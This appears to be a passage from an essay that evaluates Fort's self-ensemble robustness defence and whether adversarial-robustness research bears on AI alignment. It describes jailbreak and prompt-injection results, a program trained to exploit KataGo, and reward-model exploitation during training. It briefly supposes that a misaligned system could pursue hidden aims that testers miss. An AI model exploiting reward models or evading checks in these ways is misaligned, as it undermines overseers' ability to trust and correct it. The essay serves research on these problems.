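In his master's thesis at TU Wien and ETH Zürich, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) first rebuilt the defence from the paper's description, then switched to Fort's code once it was public. He compared eight training recipes, one for each combination of the defence's noisy input, random shuffling of the resolutions and light adversarial training. Using all three consistently gave the best results, while shuffling alone made the network less robust. He concluded that the architecture "shows promise" but that robustness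 without adversarial training, which he calls "zero-cost robustness", has not yet been achieved.

Jabary used standard single-step and many-step gradient attacks, as well as geometric patterns laid over the pictures. These attacks were not designed to get round gradient masking, so they could have made the defence look stronger than it was, but he still found no free robustness. He ran the main evaluation only on CIFAR-10 because he lacked graphics processors with the 80 GB of memory the model needs, and he advises readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

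Fort does not seem to have returned to the defence since his note. ML Anthology's index page *Fort, Stanislav*, which runs to 2026, lists later papers on attacks against language models and on using extra computation to gain robustness, but none with a title about the self-ensemble.

### Meaningful attacks on a fragile model

The corrected result counts against the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which says that meaningful-looking attacks are a sign of robustness. Ordinary gradient attacks on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own defence looked meaningful, but an adaptive attack fooled it on most pictures with changes of at most 8/255.

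Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, which also had meaningful-looking gradients but poor robustness against adaptive attacks. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it.

There are now two counterexamples to the hypothesis if it is tested by running a simple gradient attack and looking at the result. A defender could reply that "adversarial attacks" should cover every attack that works, including adaptive ones. A model would be close to human vision if every such attack had to change what the picture shows. But the hypothesis would then lose most of its usefulness, because looking at a few attacked pictures is quick, whereas finding out what every successful attack looks like requires the same exhaustive search as measuring robustness.

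The model's design may explain why it produced such pictures despite being fragile. The noise, shifts and low-resolution copies of the image steer a simple attack towards broad shapes, even if a more careful attack could still change the label with fine speckle.

### Fort's audience at EPFL

In his note, Fort also argues that the benchmark may count some reasonable answers as failures. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, he showed the audience two pictures he had attacked within the 8/255 limit. The model had changed its answer from house to road on one and from sea to mountain on the other. Given a short list of classes to choose from, the audience overwhelmingly gave the same wrong answers as the model. Fort argues that in such cases the attack has altered what the picture shows, so the model is right to change its answer.

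At face value, the demonstration is a counterexample to the assumption that a change within 8/255 never affects what people see. Two pictures are enough to refute it if people would have named the originals correctly under the same conditions. Fort does not report showing the originals with the same list of options, so readers cannot separate the effect of the attack from the difficulty of the pictures, which are already tiny and blurry without it. A short list also makes a wrong answer easier to choose, and people in a lecture hall can hear each other's answers.

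The demonstration cannot show how common such cases are. Fort selected the two pictures, and he describes the effect as happening "not infrequently" in one place and "frequently" in another, without giving a count. The released CIFAR-100 version would match the leaderboard's best model only if people sided with the attacked classifier on about 29 of the 100 test pictures. Even then, the comparison would be unfair unless the other models got the same allowance for their mistakes. A proper study would take attacked pictures at random from several models and show them alongside the originals to people who answer separately.

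The demonstration is also in tension with what Fort had written three months earlier. In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision*, he argued that no small modification would make people mistake a cat for a rocket, even if an attacker had full access to the brain, because such perturbations do not exist in general. Both positions can hold if small changes make people confuse only scenes that already look alike. A sea below a horizon and a mountain below the sky may well look alike at 32 by 32 pixels.

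## Do the argument's premises hold, and do they carry over to general AI?

Fort's wider argument could be right even though his defence failed. It depends on the assumptions that people don't share classifiers' weakness, that adversarial training can't remove it, and that alignment is similar enough to vision for progress on vision to be a step towards alignment. There is evidence against each assumption, and some of the objections come from a researcher whom Fort quotes in support.

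### Can small changes fool people?

Fort treats human vision as proof that robust vision is possible. He mentions one apparent exception in passing, an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (2018) in which adversarial pictures misled people who saw them for around 40 to 60 milliseconds. Bartoldson and colleagues note that attacks on ordinary networks fool only people who have little time to answer.

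Guo and colleagues (2022) slightly altered pictures to make individual neurons in the part of a monkey's brain that recognises objects respond as if the pictures showed something else. They found the neurons about as sensitive to these changes as the units of an adversarially trained network. But changing a neuron's response does not mean the monkey misidentifies the picture, and people still recognise the dogs in the altered pictures.

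Experiments on people have found effects of very different sizes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that the manipulations influenced people, but such an influence can be slight. Someone who picks "clock" a little more often after seeing an altered elephant may still see an elephant. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* supports Fort more directly. People agreed only weakly with the labels that networks gave to adversarial images, and agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and the list of possible answers. Much of the original agreement looked like educated guessing from features such as colour. This is another reason for caution about Fort's EPFL demonstration, because the audience there also chose from a short list.

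*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) provides the evidence that fits Fort's view least well. In its experiments, small changes to pictures strongly altered the category that people saw when the changes were found using adversarially trained networks, with a disruption rate of about 90% in one test, but not when they were found using ordinary networks. The "wormholes" of the title are short routes from a picture to one that people see as something very different. It is still an open question whether every picture has a wormhole to every category. The experiments mostly limited the total size of the change rather than the largest change to any one colour value, so the results do not translate directly to the 8/255 limit.

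Bartoldson and colleagues did use that limit. Their best CIFAR-10 model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack, and three members of the team tried to label those 2,629. They were about 25% less accurate than on the unaltered versions. Combining their answers with GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the attacked pictures no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these (roughly 280), most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

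A change within 8/255 led people to a clearly wrong answer on about 3% of the full test set. This contradicts Fort's claim that such changes do not exist in general, if he means it strictly, but a large gap remains between people and machines. The result comes from only three researchers labelling tiny pictures, and most of their mistakes may have been less drastic than taking a cat for a rocket.

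These figures may also understate how vulnerable people are. Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so these attacks all used a neural network as a stand-in. A stronger attack might fool people more often. Fort's belief that full access to the brain would not help an attacker is therefore untested.

The main objection in the comments on Fort's post was to this premise. A reader remembered two portraits, one clearly of a man and one of a woman, that seemed to differ only slightly in hue. Another reader looked at the pair for about 45 seconds and listed differences in the hairline, eyebrows, nose and jaw, so the pair is a poor counterexample.

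### Does adversarial training stop working at scale?

Fort argues that adversarial training cannot scale because it has to patch an astronomical number of regions one at a time. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how it does scale. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results:

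error under attack = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the error that remains however large they get. With synthetic pictures of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%.

The three human labellers would also have scored about 90% on the whole attacked test set, assuming they correctly labelled every picture that the network did. On this estimate, adversarial training would eventually reach human level, but only with an impractical amount of computation. It would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the team's best model used. 25,000 high-end graphics processors would need about 3,000 years to do them.

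Fort is therefore right that scale alone is not a practical route, and Bartoldson and colleagues also call for better algorithms and architectures. But their results do not support his reason. If training removed errors region by region, 300 million pictures would fix a negligible share of 10¹⁰⁰ regions. Yet their model classified 73.71% of the test pictures correctly under attack, so it must have learned something that also applies to pictures and attacks it was not trained on. Fort could reply that this helps little when an attacker needs only one failure.

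Scaling has since brought further gains. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues switched to a different type of network and reached 71.31% on CIFAR-10. A larger network reached 72.17%, and training the smaller one three times as long gave 72.52%. The larger network, trained five times as long, reached 74.97%.

Bunzel compiled the best RobustBench scores as they stood in July 2026. The accuracy figures are percentages:

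| Pictures | Classes | Limit on each change | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 99.50 | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8/255 | 96.08 | 75.13 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4/255 | 91.00 | 78.80 | 62.12 |

Fort expected adversarial training to struggle with more classes and higher resolution. The drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 fits this, but it could also be because CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training pictures per class. ImageNet has more classes and much larger pictures than CIFAR-100, yet its best model does better than the best CIFAR-100 model. This is only weak evidence against Fort's expectation, because the changes an attacker can make to ImageNet pictures are limited to half the size.

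The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. In a July 2024 talk, Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the first adaptive evaluation of Fort's defence, described a plateau. He said that in 2020 the trend on CIFAR-10 seemed to point to about 90% by 2024, but the field came nowhere near that. The lack of newer entries may partly reflect a change of interest. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that research has shifted to large language models, where they think the situation is even worse.

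### Does alignment have the same shape?

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told alignment researchers that the differences between the fields mostly make their work harder. In vision, the correct answer is the picture's original label. The attacker has a fixed limit on how much the picture can change and can follow the gradient, which was also used to train the network. For language models, nobody can write down a function that equals 1 whenever the model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even with such a function, an automated attack would need a score that rises smoothly as the attack nears success, and it would have to search through separate words instead of continuous colour values.

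These differences matter because researchers have trouble even with image classifiers, where defences are easy to check. Carlini showed this with a defence from a leading computer security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on unaltered pictures, and the defenders' own attack, which should have lowered that figure, raised it to nearly 100%. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

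A commenter in another LessWrong discussion raised a related problem for adversarial training, which needs a rule for what the attacker may do and a correct label for every attacked input. In vision, the perturbation limit supplies both, because researchers assume that a picture changed within the limit keeps its label. An AI system searching for ways to reshape the world has no such limit, and a small change to a plan can turn a good outcome into a bad one. Developers could ask people to judge each case, but that is slow, and people's judgements of value may also have weak points.

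Another difference is that an image classifier fails when someone feeds it a picture designed to fool it, whereas a misaligned system might cause harm in pursuit of its own aims with nobody attacking it. Carlini replies that an adversary is a good way to estimate the worst case. If someone trying to make a model fail cannot do it, the model is very unlikely to fail that way by chance.

Testing works well for accidental failures. For a system with its own aims, it works only if the testers search for opportunities at least as well as the system does, and a more capable system might find some that they missed.

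*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes what may be the closest link between the two problems. Developers often train an AI system using a second one, such as a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Training pushes the main system towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, training tends to find them, much as a gradient attack finds a picture that a classifier gets wrong. This can happen without an outside attacker or a system with hidden aims. It already happens on a small scale, since reward models for language systems sometimes give high scores to gibberish.

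FAR.AI also has evidence that greater ability does not remove such weaknesses. Its researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go. The program won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Some differences from image classification make alignment easier. Every mistake lowers a classifier's accuracy, but a general AI system may only need to avoid catastrophic mistakes. FAR.AI gives the example of a self-driving car that strangers can trick into circling the block, which is annoying but much less serious than a crash.

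Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's founder, asked Carlini whether text might be easier to defend than images, and Carlini agreed that it might. An image can have a million continuous values, while a text might have a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 options. That still allows about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts, so there could still be very many rare failures. Carlini was more worried about testing. He said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but he didn't think anyone could do this for a language model. Four months later, his team's attack on Fort's defence exceeded the perturbation limit, so even tests of image defences can go wrong.

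#### Have language-model safeguards improved?

By 2026, Fort's complaint that users routinely got round the guardrails on language models no longer applied to every leading model. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four of them, looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at a cost of under $300 per model. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

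Models have also become better at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against the best model from any other developer. According to the post, preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

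These results still leave room for many failures. FAR.AI tested only a selection of attacks and warns that skilled attackers can probably find more. Weeks earlier, the US government had restricted access to Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, which has since been addressed, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* (2026). This sequence looks much like the patching Fort complained about.

The results are also hard to compare with robust accuracy in vision, where the attacker has the model's weights and unlimited attempts. Much of the protection comes from systems outside the model, including input and output filters and monitoring of its reasoning. All of this protection is against misuse, and a model that refuses dangerous requests from users could still have aims that its developers do not want.

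### Does vision have to come first?

Fort ends his case with a quotation from Carlini, which he says comes from an AI safety workshop at ICML 2024, a machine learning conference in Vienna. In Fort's version, Carlini says that researchers in adversarial machine learning wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere", and that alignment researchers have a harder problem and less time. Fort put the same words on a slide in Prague that October.

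Fort's paraphrase of Carlini's talk is stronger than the transcript, which does not contain the words "got nowhere". In the transcript, Carlini said the field had made "very limited progress on this one small problem" and that alignment researchers had "maybe less time". Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) quotes the first phrase as "very very very limited progress", so Fort's paraphrase is fairly close in tone.

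It is probably the same talk. Carlini spoke at the Vienna Alignment Workshop, which FAR.AI's summary, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), dates to 21 July, just before the conference. ICML (2024) held its own safety workshop on 26 July, whose programme lists four invited talks without naming the speakers. Carlini could have made a similar remark there, but the wording is so close that the simpler explanation is that the first event was described loosely.

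Fort leaves out the advice Carlini went on to give, and that omission matters more than the wording. Carlini told alignment researchers not to choose a problem that is a "strict superset of the adversarial example problem", because they would lose if they did. He said there were many ways to avoid such a problem, but he did not describe any. Fort draws the opposite lesson from the same history, that the safety community should work on adversarial examples because it cannot avoid them.

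Fort treats solving adversarial attacks on image classifiers as a necessary step toward alignment because the two problems have a similar structure. But problems can be similar without one being part of the other. The step would be necessary only if every workable approach to alignment depended on it, and Fort does not show that.

FAR.AI had already sketched a way to make alignment depend less on robustness. It prefers "fault tolerant" methods, which still work when some of the AI systems involved have exploitable weaknesses. Developers could prevent the main system from querying the tools that check it, or use several independent checks so that one failure does not defeat them all. They could also periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the current overseer, which would then only have to avoid being exploited the same way twice.

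A full solution to adversarial robustness may not arrive in time to help with alignment. In 2023 FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, which is in some ways a less demanding standard than classifying every attacked image correctly. These estimates are subjective, but anyone who accepts them has a reason not to make alignment depend on a solution.

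Fault tolerance faces a difficulty similar to the one Fort's self-ensemble ran into, because attacks often transfer between models and an attacker can combine several attacks to mislead several checks at once. FAR.AI acknowledges this, and also that some small core of the system would still have to be trustworthy. It expects that a solution to one hard robustness problem, such as stopping AI systems from exploiting their reward models, could be adapted to solve many others.

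That partly supports Fort's case, because alignment may well require robustness somewhere, but it doesn't show that researchers should start with small changes to photographs. FAR.AI considers image classification a poor proxy for the advanced systems that concern alignment researchers, and would rather study language models and game-playing programs. If the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) is right, even a classifier that succeeds on the vision benchmark might not categorize images as people do.
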